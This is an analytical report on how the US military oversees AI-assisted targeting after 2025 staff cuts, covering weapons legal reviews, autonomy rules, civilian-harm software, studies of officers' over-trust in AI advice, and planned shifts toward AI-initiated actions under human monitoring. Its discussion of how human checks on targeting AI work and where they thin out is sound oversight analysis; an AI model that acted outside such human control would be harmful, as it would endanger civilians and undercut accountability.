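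The radar hunter may also need approval from senior officials. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires the under secretary for policy, another under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve most weapons that choose their own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify that a lawyer has completed a preliminary review before they approve development, and that a full legal review is complete before they approve fielding. The Pentagon's general counsel, its chief civilian lawyer, coordinates on both reviews.

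The radar hunter needs this approval if its operator can set it to attack any radar of a certain model. It is then autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group. This applies even if the munition also has a setting for selecting specific targets. If the operator can only select one radar or one particular group of vehicles, the munition is semi-autonomous and still needs a legal review, but not the senior approvals.

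Some defensive weapons that select their own targets are exempt from senior approval, including supervised systems that protect a manned base or ship from incoming missiles. When the directive came out, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it also does not cover early laboratory work or field experiments.

The directive still lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. A waiver would remove the preliminary legal review and the senior officials' check that the final one had taken place. Each service would still have a separate duty to ensure a legal review, and the directive's testing requirements would still apply. A lawyer would therefore still examine the radar hunter, but perhaps only after the Army had settled its design, when changes cost more.

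### Which lawyers sign?

The uniformed legal corps handle most of the reviews. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (Army Regulation 27-53, 2019), which replaced the 1979 rule, assigns reviews to the National Security Law Division in the Judge Advocate General's office. As of 2017, the Navy's Judge Advocate General reviewed all potential weapons through the office's international and operational law branch. The Air Force's Judge Advocate General was responsible for ensuring that reviews took place but could delegate this to the head of a similar directorate.

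Civilian lawyers handle some important exceptions. Under the Air Force's 2011 rules, the service's general counsel reviewed weapons from special access programmes, which are kept more secret than ordinary classified work. The Navy's civilian lawyers advised on whether new systems complied with arms control agreements. The Pentagon's general counsel gives guidance on significant legal issues across the department.

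The removal of the Army and Air Force Judge Advocates General in February 2025 affected the offices that sign weapons reviews. The removal is connected more directly to these reviews than to strike advice. A new Judge Advocate General could appoint a different head of the reviewing division, accept weaker evidence for the radar hunter, or overrule a reviewer who had doubts.

The divisions' specialists presumably did most of the work before February 2025 and could continue without a permanent chief. The Air Force rule on delegation allowed for that. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI that lawyers in different services also often ask each other to agree with their opinions. A Navy lawyer could therefore object to a weak Army opinion on the radar hunter, although asking for agreement was customary rather than required. Each service that buys the same weapon must also obtain its own review.

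Hegseth's 2026 review of legal offices could have a larger effect. He wanted civilians to take over acquisition law while judge advocates kept the law of armed conflict, and a weapons review involves both. If the reviews moved to the civilian general counsels, the reviewers might know more about contracts and software programmes, but they would probably have less experience of combat. They would also lack the legal protection that judge advocates have against interference with their independent advice.

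### Is targeting software a weapon?

Suppose the Army also buys a program that shows a ranked list of possible targets on a screen at headquarters. It puts the radar first, an ammunition store second and a row of parked lorries third. An officer decides which to attack.

Under the definitions the services used in 2017, this program is probably not a weapon. The Air Force defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure, destroy or disable. The Army included parts of a weapon system only if they had "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which ranking software does not have. The Navy's definition was broader and included components required for a weapon's operation, which would cover the recognition software inside the radar hunter. But a missile can usually operate without a ranked list, so even the Navy's definition may not cover the headquarters program.

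Directive 5000.01 has the same gap. It requires both weapons and information systems to comply with the law, including the law of war, but it requires an attorney's review only for weapons, so no lawyer has to examine the ranking program before the Army buys it.

A reasonable counterargument is that Maven and the launchers it is used with have become one weapon system, and that a lawyer should review them together. The directive on autonomy lists finding, identifying and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need. A Maven user can rank targets, match them to launchers and send the strike order from one screen.

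However, the same directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the list of functions does not settle whether a separate program is covered. The ranking code clearly needs a review if engineers build it into an armed drone. If the same code runs on a headquarters server, the need for a review depends on a judgment about how closely the server is tied to the weapons. Officials who want to field the code quickly have a reason to say the server is not closely tied to them.

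| | Radar-hunting munition | Target-ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Finds a radar and explodes on it | Changes which targets staff look at first |
| Weapons review | Required | Probably not required if it is a separate product |
| Senior approval | Required before development and fielding if it selects targets, with exceptions | Not required while people select the targets |
| Testing under the autonomy directive | Required | Required only if it counts as part of a weapon system |
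| Likely harm from an error | One wrong object per munition | The same mistake across many proposed targets |
| Check on each use | Operators and commanders, before launch | Analysts, lawyers and commanders, before each strike |

The program's errors could do more damage than the munition's, even though the program gets less scrutiny at the start. A munition that mistakes an airport radar for a military one destroys that radar, but a program that has learned to treat a common type of clinic as a barracks can put dozens of clinics near the top of the list. Each target would still need human approval, but the staff would see every one of those clinics labeled a barracks with high confidence.

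Defenders of the current rules can fairly reply that a person still chooses every target. Military lawyers can also advise on the program without a formal weapons review, as they sometimes do for other new methods of warfare.

Extending the present review unchanged to ranking software would achieve little. The software causes no injury itself and belongs to no prohibited class, and if asked whether it is indiscriminate, its supporters would answer that a person decides what to attack. The present review's three questions date from a time when the weapon and the decision to use it were easier to separate. A useful review would examine matters such as how often the software mislabels civilian buildings, whether staff can see the age of its data, and how many proposals they can check in an hour.

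The gap in weapons reviews predates the cuts. The definitions and the wording of Directive 5000.01 were in place by 2020, when Maven was already in development. But the gap makes the cuts matter more, because a program that has had no weapons review depends entirely on the people who check its output.

### When does an update need a new review?

Unlike an artillery shell, recognition software can change after a lawyer approves it. Developers can retrain it every month, and the new version may make different mistakes.

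Suppose an update to the radar hunter raises the share of military radars it recognises from 90 to 94 percent, but also raises the share of airport radars it mistakes for military ones from 1 to 6 percent. The developers report the first change as an improvement. The munition keeps its name and appearance, but the lawyer's opinion relies on test results that no longer describe how it performs.

The directive on autonomy partly deals with this by requiring services to ensure a legal review of any intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon that already has senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. Changes made after the first operational tests also need appropriate testing.

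The directive does not say how much an algorithm must change to count as a modification that needs a new legal review. Correcting the battery display obviously does not need one, while adding lorries to the list of targets does. The update with the airport radars falls between these cases, and its average score gives the developers no reason to call a lawyer. A working group of officials can advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when the service asks.

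Reviewing every update in full would be impractical. A service with 20 AI weapons, each updated monthly, would have to review 240 updates a year. Delay can also be dangerous, since an update may fix an error that endangers civilians. The same directive requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the weapons quickly.

One workable answer is for the first legal opinion to set limits. The lawyer could approve the radar hunter for use in deserts against three named types of radar, provided its false match rate stays below 2 percent on a fixed set of civilian images. Updates within those limits would need only a test report. The airport radar update would exceed them, so the lawyer would have to review it. This approach resembles the directive's idea of a change "outside the scope" of an approval. It works only if someone independent runs the tests.

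If the ranking program never had a weapons review, there is no earlier legal opinion to check its updates against. Developers could replace its model overnight, and the lawyers on the next shift would still see the same screen.

### What has changed since 2025?

The U.S. Department of War's official list of its directives, *DoW Issuances*, still included all three relevant ones in August 2026. Directive 5000.01 last changed in July 2022. The list shows no changes to Directive 2311.01, on compliance with the law of war, since July 2020, or to the autonomy directive since January 2023, although a 2026 order calls for revising autonomy policy.

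Faster purchasing does not formally remove the requirement for legal review either. As of 2017, the Pentagon had quicker procedures for buying urgent equipment that it could field in under two years, but it had no quicker procedure for the legal review and did not exempt this equipment from it. Army Regulation 27-53 expressly covers off-the-shelf and rapid-fielding purchases. An instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2011) allowed no waivers of any part of its review rules.

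Speed can still weaken a review. In a July 2025 memo, Hegseth gave colonels and Navy captains authority to buy small drones. A colonel who buys 50 commercial drones and later adds explosives may not know, as a headquarters programme office would, that the weapon must go to the lawyers. If nobody tells the reviewing division about the weapon, it cannot review it. Quick purchases also leave less time for trials, so a reviewer may receive results from 20 flights instead of the 300 that a slower programme would have produced.

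The cut to operational testing is a stronger reason for concern. The office of the director of operational test and evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming. Under the autonomy directive, the office sets standards for these tests, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and can order more tests after a software change. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 troops and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, arguing that some of its work was redundant.

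The cut left fewer independent people to question test data. Legal reviewers still have data, because the services run most of their own tests. But a programme office has an interest in good results, and might test the radar hunter only against clear images of military radars. A specialist in the test office could insist on adding airport radars, poor weather and decoys. A lawyer may not know that these trials are missing, because the report would look complete without them.

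Smaller programmes may see little difference, because the test office never oversaw all of them closely. The directive also requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not the office oversees it. The loss is likely to matter most for large AI programmes that change often, because they need repeated tests and the office has a role in ordering those tests.

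The cuts could plausibly weaken reviews in this way, but there is no known case of a lawyer approving an AI weapon on poor evidence because of them. Such a case would be hard to discover because the Pentagon generally keeps the lawyers' opinions confidential as legal advice, and many also contain classified information or trade secrets. A drop in the number of reviews would not prove much by itself, since the services might have bought fewer new weapons.

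The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the cuts have affected weapons reviews. The Army and Navy rules, as described in 2017, required permanent files of the legal opinions, so Congress could request the evidence without asking for the opinions to be published. Useful figures would include how many AI weapons and updates each office reviewed before and after February 2025, how many lawyers did the work, and how often they sent a weapon back for more tests.

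## Can software replace the staff who were cut?

While the Center was losing most of its staff in 2025, it was developing two AI tools that could do part of their work. One adds information about civilians to the maps in Maven, and the other is an assistant that helps military staff analyse that information.

The Center was exploring AI tools before its staff were cut. The Department of Defense's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025) reports that in the year to September 2024, when the Center was still hiring, it was studying how an Army corps put civilian information into Maven, and two contractors were looking for useful AI products. This timing does not fit the claim in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* that Hegseth fired most of the civilian harm staff and replaced them with AI. The Pentagon didn't create the tools to fill the gap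 left by the cuts, but they could still fill some of it.

### Two tools for showing where civilians are

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), now public, covers fiscal year 2025 and briefly describes both tools. The first is a "civilian environment layer", a set of information displayed on a headquarters' shared map. A planner looking at the missile depot would see the clinic behind it on the same screen as the launchers, provided someone had added the clinic to the layer.

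The annual report does not list the data in the layer, but the layer probably covers some of what the commands' Civilian Environment Teams were meant to study. The Center designed it for targeting staff and intelligence officers as well as civil affairs troops, who deal with local people and authorities.

The Center needed specialists to build the layer. It started with methods that civil affairs units had tried in exercises. It sent an artillery targeting technician to exercises at two Army corps to make the layer work with NATO allies' systems, and another specialist adapted the layer for combatant command headquarters.

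The second tool, the assistant, is a prototype that runs on AskSage, the Army's generative AI platform. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army opened a workspace based on AskSage in May 2025 and that about 19,000 people joined in less than 45 days. The Center added its own knowledge base on civilian harm to the platform. It hasn't listed the contents, but in 2025 it also wrote ten guidance notes, on subjects such as targeting and assessing civilian harm, and collected the programme's training material in a digital library.

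A planner could presumably ask the assistant which buildings near the depot supply the town with water, and get a written answer based on the civilian data and the Center's guidance. The planner would still have to check where the answer came from, because language models can write convincing sentences that are false.

It is also unclear how easily the assistant could work with secret target folders. The Army's workspace is approved for controlled unclassified information, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The Center and an unnamed company tested a version connected to Maven, but the annual report does not say which network they used.

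### What the 97 percent figure measures

That test took place during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise the XVIII Airborne Corps holds three times a year to try out new technology, according to St Clair (2025). With the software, the corps's civil affairs staff validated civilian environment information in 97 percent less time. Validating probably means checking, for example, that a building recorded as a clinic is still a clinic.

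The Intercept described the saving as a reduction in the time needed to produce civilian assessments, which is a broader task. To assess the effects of striking the depot, staff would also have to work out how many people use the clinic, when they come and what would happen to them if the power failed.

If validation takes 97 percent less time, the same team can validate about 33 times as many sites. The Center did not publish the original time, so it could have fallen from 100 hours to three or from 100 minutes to three.

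The Center also published nothing about accuracy. Time savings are not evidence of accuracy, because software that confirmed every entry without checking would save even more time. If the assistant wrongly confirmed that an abandoned school was empty after displaced families had moved in, staff would finish sooner than if they had phoned an aid group, but they would know less about who was inside.

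Missed sites are a separate problem, because validation starts with the sites already in the records. Suppose a town has 200 places that forces should protect, and the records contain 180 of them. The staff could validate all 180 in three hours without a mistake and still not know about the other 20.

The result comes from one exercise, and there is no public evidence that a command has used the assistant in a real operation. Wartime information may be much worse than exercise data. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that logistics data can be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time it reaches a corps. Reports about families moving between villages are unlikely to be much fresher than reports about a unit's own supplies.

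No independent evaluator appears to have compared the assistant with experienced staff. A fair test would assign two teams the same town, let only one use the assistant, and check both teams' work against a verified list of sites. It would count missed and mislabelled sites as well as the hours each team spent. Three other Army corps have asked for improved versions, which suggests that users find the assistant helpful but doesn't show that its answers are right.

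Even if the saving is real, it applies only to validation. Civilian harm staff also advised commanders, challenged identifications and investigated strikes. Suppose validation takes 40 percent of a ten-person team's time. Cutting that time by 97 percent saves about 39 percent of the team's hours, so about six people could do the work of ten. For the same saving to make up for a cut from ten people to one, as at Central Command, validation would have to take up 93 percent of the team's time.

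### The case for using software

There is a good case for using the tools to help people. Even before the cuts, the small civilian harm teams could not examine every target, and planners can use a shared map when no specialist has time to visit them. An officer on a night shift who sees on the map that a clinic is next to a targeted depot can question the strike without first knowing whom to ask.

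An unnamed defense official told The Intercept that the Maven-based tool gave civilians in war zones a "better layer of protection", referring to the civilian environment layer, not Maven's ability to find targets. This is a reasonable view of what the layer could do, but the official gave no figures to support it.

Software could also help after a strike. The Center commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, to study how to assess civilian harm in a large war, where investigators may be unable to examine every incident separately. The institute drew on more than 25 expert interviews, and its recommendations included using AI to analyse the data.

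Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could also help fix targeting errors, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. If the target folder listed a building as a warehouse but the map showed a school, someone would have to find out which was right before the strike.

The school in Minab shows why this could help. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Yet Hudson wrote in a July 2026 commentary that the school had a public website with photographs of students. An automatic check might have found the school, although the website alone doesn't prove that it was correctly marked on a public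 map.

The check would take little staff time if it produced few false alarms. If a command examined 1,000 targets a day and the software flagged 5 percent of them, one person could review the 50 cases in a little over eight hours, at ten minutes each. If it flagged 40 percent, the command would need eight people, who might start dismissing flags to keep up.

Public maps are also incomplete, especially in poor or rural areas, and an enemy could add a false hospital to protect a depot. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look again, not proof that the target is civilian. Finding no mismatch is even weaker evidence, because a clinic that opened last month may appear on neither map.

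### When both maps share the same error

An outside source is useful because its errors are less likely to match the military's own. But Maven is reducing the number of separate systems. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data.

A single platform makes it easier to combine information, but one outdated entry could then appear in both the target folder and the civilian layer, and the assistant might treat the match as confirmation. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting manual suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. This works only if the platforms' data come from independent sources.

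Some dangers don't appear on a map of buildings. In 2024 the Center began working with weapons experts on gaps in the methods for estimating collateral damage, including how to account for people passing through a target area and for the damage when ammunition stored at a target explodes. For example, a map layer could correctly show an empty field beside an ammunition depot but not the market held there on Thursdays.

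Better detection can put civilians in danger if nobody finds out who they are. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home.

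The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody established that the men in it were civilians. A map of clinics and schools would not have shown that either. Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### Do people question machine advice?

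These errors will come to light before a strike only if someone doubts the software's output. Before the cuts took hold, Central Command had put red team members and civilian environment analysts into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. Their job included challenging identifications. A software assistant can suggest questions, but a planner can ignore them or never ask for them.

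Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries link several flawed algorithms and that people tend to accept the results without checking them. Recent experimental evidence on future officers is more encouraging.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries,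 who had done the same task in 2022.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent, but those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time, or about once in 12, and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI.

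The cadets' training may explain some of the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it because the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

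The experiment also measured the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. The reported rates were almost identical, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but they may exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, they counted 516 cadet rounds, and the design would produce only about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer would not be rejecting advice.

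Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. An officer might likewise dismiss a correct warning, drawn from a public map, that the target is a school.

The public comparison group came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They found that undue trust in AI varied with experience, in a pattern like the overconfidence of people who have learned only a little about a subject. A short introduction to the new assistant might therefore make staff more confident without making them better at spotting its errors. The cadets knew more about AI than the public group and paid more attention to whether the source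 of the advice was well tested.

These results transfer only partly to a headquarters. The cadets were not experienced targeting officers and faced no real deaths or pressure from a commander. They could also compare each aircraft with a guide, while a planner often cannot tell from a roof whether a building is a clinic. Good software may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from trusting automation too much when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

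The mistake that matters most with a civilian map is failing to act because the software raises no alarm. The experiment could not test this because every participant looked at an aircraft before receiving advice, whereas a planner who sees no clinic on the screen may never look at the building. As a safeguard, someone could examine a random sample of targets that the software did not flag, without first seeing its labels. This would take staff time, but it would also give the command an estimate of how many sites the software misses.

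### Learning from the software's mistakes

The command would also need records of strikes that went wrong. The Pentagon cancelled the database meant to hold them, and the Center has begun looking at whether existing platforms could temporarily replace it. Without such records, the assistant's knowledge base may contain general guidance but few records of recent errors.

The US may not even record whether it used AI in individual strikes, according to *We want to use it for everything*, a news article reposted by Newswav. Airwars reported that in early 2024 a Central Command official publicly confirmed that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, and investigators of that case at least know to examine the software's role.

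The Center's remaining staff are the people best placed to study such cases, but officials told The Intercept that they are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. They can keep improving the assistant's general guidance, but they cannot find out for themselves whether a tool like it would have caught the error.

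## Which other checks remain in force?

The argument that the safeguards are intact starts from the fact that the 2025 cuts removed nobody with the power to cancel a strike. Commanders can still reject any target Maven proposes. The people removed could object to a strike, but commanders could always overrule a red team, a civilian harm officer or a judge advocate.

### The case that the safeguards are intact

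Instruction 3000.17 is the only one of the main rules protecting civilians in a strike that came from the civilian harm programme. The others are older, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has repealed any of them.

| Rule | Latest public evidence of its status | What it can do before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding on US forces; the Pentagon's directive on complying with it was still on the official list in August 2026 | Forces must cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian |
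| Commanders' responsibility | Restated in the April 2026 targeting manual, according to Bloomberg | The commander can refuse the strike |
| Collateral damage estimates | No known repeal, but the current manual isn't public | A high estimate can send the decision to the defense secretary or the president |
| No-strike lists | No known repeal, but the current manual isn't public | Can stop a strike on a listed place |
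| Instruction 3000.17 | In force in May 2026; a policy review is due by December 31 | Commands must gather information about civilians, but this cannot block a strike |

Central Command's record before the programme supports this case. Its own civilian casualty policy, issued in 2016, stressed taking all feasible precautions in attacks. In 2021, the year before the action plan, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed joint doctrine and their own procedures for choosing and striking targets, but found faults in how they documented and reported civilian casualties afterwards. If staff followed the targeting rules before CHMR existed, they can presumably follow them without it now.

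A strike can be lawful even if no CHMR specialist advised on it. Commanders also have a military reason to be careful, because bombing the wrong warehouse doesn't destroy the enemy's missiles.

This shows that commanders still have the authority to stop a bad strike, but not that they will recognize one. The 2021 evaluation tested whether staff followed the procedures, and staff can follow every step even when the target folder wrongly lists a clinic as a warehouse. Fifteen months later, the Pentagon's action plan described misidentification as a frequent cause of civilian harm, so the older checks had evidently been letting mistakes through.

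The older checks also have a larger workload now. Lyngaas reported that US forces needed more people to review and approve targets as data analysis and AI allowed them to strike more. The Pentagon cut the civilian harm staff while that need was growing.

The Pentagon's guidelines on AI are not always followed, and the office that helps teach them is also short of staff. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of the technology. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Some of the projects identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after the military began using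 it. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, are not enough to show how common these problems are. But the tenets are only guidance, and a project can go ahead without meeting them.

### Does a person make every lethal decision?

Pentagon officials say human judgment remains a check on AI-assisted targeting. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." In June an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision" when he announced a network of AI agents to help commanders.

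Public accounts of the Iran war fit these statements. Sources told Lyngaas that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped flag possible targets, which commanders then considered.

The written rules require less human control than the officials promise. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons lets the military field weapons that select their own targets, and it requires only "appropriate" human judgment. So the Pentagon could probably stop having a person approve each strike without breaking a written rule, as long as it considered the remaining supervision appropriate. The officials are describing current practice, which is easier to change than a law.

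Admiral Frank Bradley, who now heads Special Operations Command, can foresee AI determining which targets to hit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He added that people would first need confidence that AI would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

### The targeting manual of April 2026

The Joint Staff's latest revision of the targeting manual, a copy of which Bloomberg reviewed, contains new material on reducing civilian harm and a new chapter on the future of targeting, which covers AI. A Joint Staff spokesperson called both "key updates" and said the revision had taken several years.

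The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. If Maven proposes a strike on the missile depot today, nothing happens until an officer orders it. The manual also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system could begin the strike itself, and a person would have to notice any mistake in time to stop the strike.

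The difference matters most when staff run out of time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, 20 of them wrong, and staff have time to check only 600. If a person must check and approve each strike, the other 400 targets wait. If strikes go ahead unless someone stops them, forces attack those 400 unchecked, including eight wrong targets if the errors are spread evenly.

The passage is a forecast. The manual does not put this arrangement into effect, and joint manuals do not bind commanders. According to the manual, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg called the manual the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The passages Bloomberg quotes support only the narrower conclusion that military planners think they may need such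 systems.

The manual also warns that forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that commanders remain responsible whatever automated tool they use. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The manual calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, so each command may have to decide how much review counts as oversight.

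All the services use the manual, so its new material on civilian harm could reach officers who have never worked with a CHMR specialist. But by the time the revision came out, most of the specialists who could have helped them apply it had gone.

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, could have settled some of these questions. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. The Pentagon has also been planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

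CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover both the drone that carries the explosive and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This broader definition could bring some targeting software under the directive's testing and review rules for the first time.

### Is the Pentagon complying with the law on civilian harm?

Two federal laws require the Pentagon to work on civilian harm. Section 184 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the defense secretary to operate the Center and lists its duties. A note attached to section 134 requires a senior civilian official to "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" a policy on civilian casualties. The policy must include, among other things, uniform standards for recording incidents and a way for the public to submit allegations. Instruction 3000.17 is the Pentagon's policy under this law.

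In May 2026 the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own instruction because it lacked many of the people and tools meant to carry it out. To ensure compliance with both laws, the report recommended a plan listing the staff and tools the Pentagon needed and the risks it was accepting.

Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, saw no need for one. He argued that the Pentagon had met the requirements of the section 134 note by appointing the official, and that it was complying with section 184 because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and that section 184 gives the Center specific tasks.

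The inspector general has the better argument on the section 134 note. Appointing an official to oversee compliance does not mean any oversight takes place, and Colby's reply described none. His position on section 184 is somewhat stronger, because the Center exists and produces some work. But having full-time staff does not prove that it performs all its duties, especially without the database meant to support some of them.

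The inspector general slightly overstates the note by reading it as requiring the Pentagon to "fully comply" with its policy. The words quoted in the report require an official to oversee compliance, and an official could do that conscientiously and still find failures. "May not comply" is therefore about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows. Even the Joint Staff, which disputed the finding, kept those words in its suggested rewording.

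A second recommendation was that the Joint Staff send commands sample materials, such as training on cognitive bias and a policy on positive identification. The Joint Staff partly agreed, but said it could not speed up its five-phase process for sharing lessons without risking their quality.

Both recommendations were unresolved when the report came out on May 13, 2026, and the inspector general asked for fuller replies by June 12. The dispute over the compliance plan still appeared open in July, when Democratic lawmakers complained to Hegseth that Colby had refused to produce one.

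Colby's review of civilian harm policy could lead to changes in Instruction 3000.17. A shorter instruction would be easier to comply with, but the note would still set its minimum contents.

Neither law gives anyone the power to stop a strike. The Center's duties include guidance, training and lessons learned. These can prevent a mistake only by improving what commanders and their staff know before a strike.

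### What Congress can do

The lawmakers complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) and asked Hegseth to answer a list of questions by July 19. One was whether Central Command had finished its civilian harm policy before the Iran war began in February 2026, since the policy had still been a draft a year earlier. Another was how the Pentagon had used $11.6 million that Congress provided for "conflict operations analysis" in fiscal year 2026 and intended for CHMR. That is more than the Center's annual budget before the cuts.

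Such a letter cannot force Hegseth to answer, let alone delay a strike. Democrats will take control of the defense committees on January 3, 2027, after winning both chambers in the November elections, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They will then be able to hold hearings and subpoena documents, which will make the same questions harder to ignore.

Companies may be slower to answer requests from Congress, including any to Palantir for Maven's records. In November Trump told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Even with full cooperation, hearings would mostly examine strikes that had already happened.

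Congress can set rules in advance through the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June 2026 with detailed requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI, described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The systems it covers would need:

- supervision by a human operator
- a way for people to intervene or shut the system down
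- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

The bill would also create a repository of system failures and near misses and order a study of whether using AI erodes essential military skills. It would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the process by changing a directive. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

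A way to shut a system down could stop a bad strike, but only if the person watching realises that the target is a clinic. The records would be useful mainly after a strike, when they could show investigators whether software had proposed the target and why. Instruction 3000.17 does not require commands to record this. A repository of near misses could also help prevent a later strike if it revealed that the software often confused clinics with warehouses. The final definitions will determine whether any of this would apply to a program that only ranks targets. None of the provisions Liang describes would restore the civilian harm staff.

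The House committee's much less demanding version would tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI while considering many of the same issues. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the Iran war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which most of the Senate's AI provisions are based, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

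### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Companies that sell AI to the military can also restrict its use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that it allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. When the company refused, Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, the Associated Press reported. Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has already deployed, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

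There are reasonable arguments for and against letting suppliers restrict how the military uses their models. A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and Anthropic's chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But a company is not accountable to voters for how the country fights, and it could endanger troops by switching off a model during an operation.

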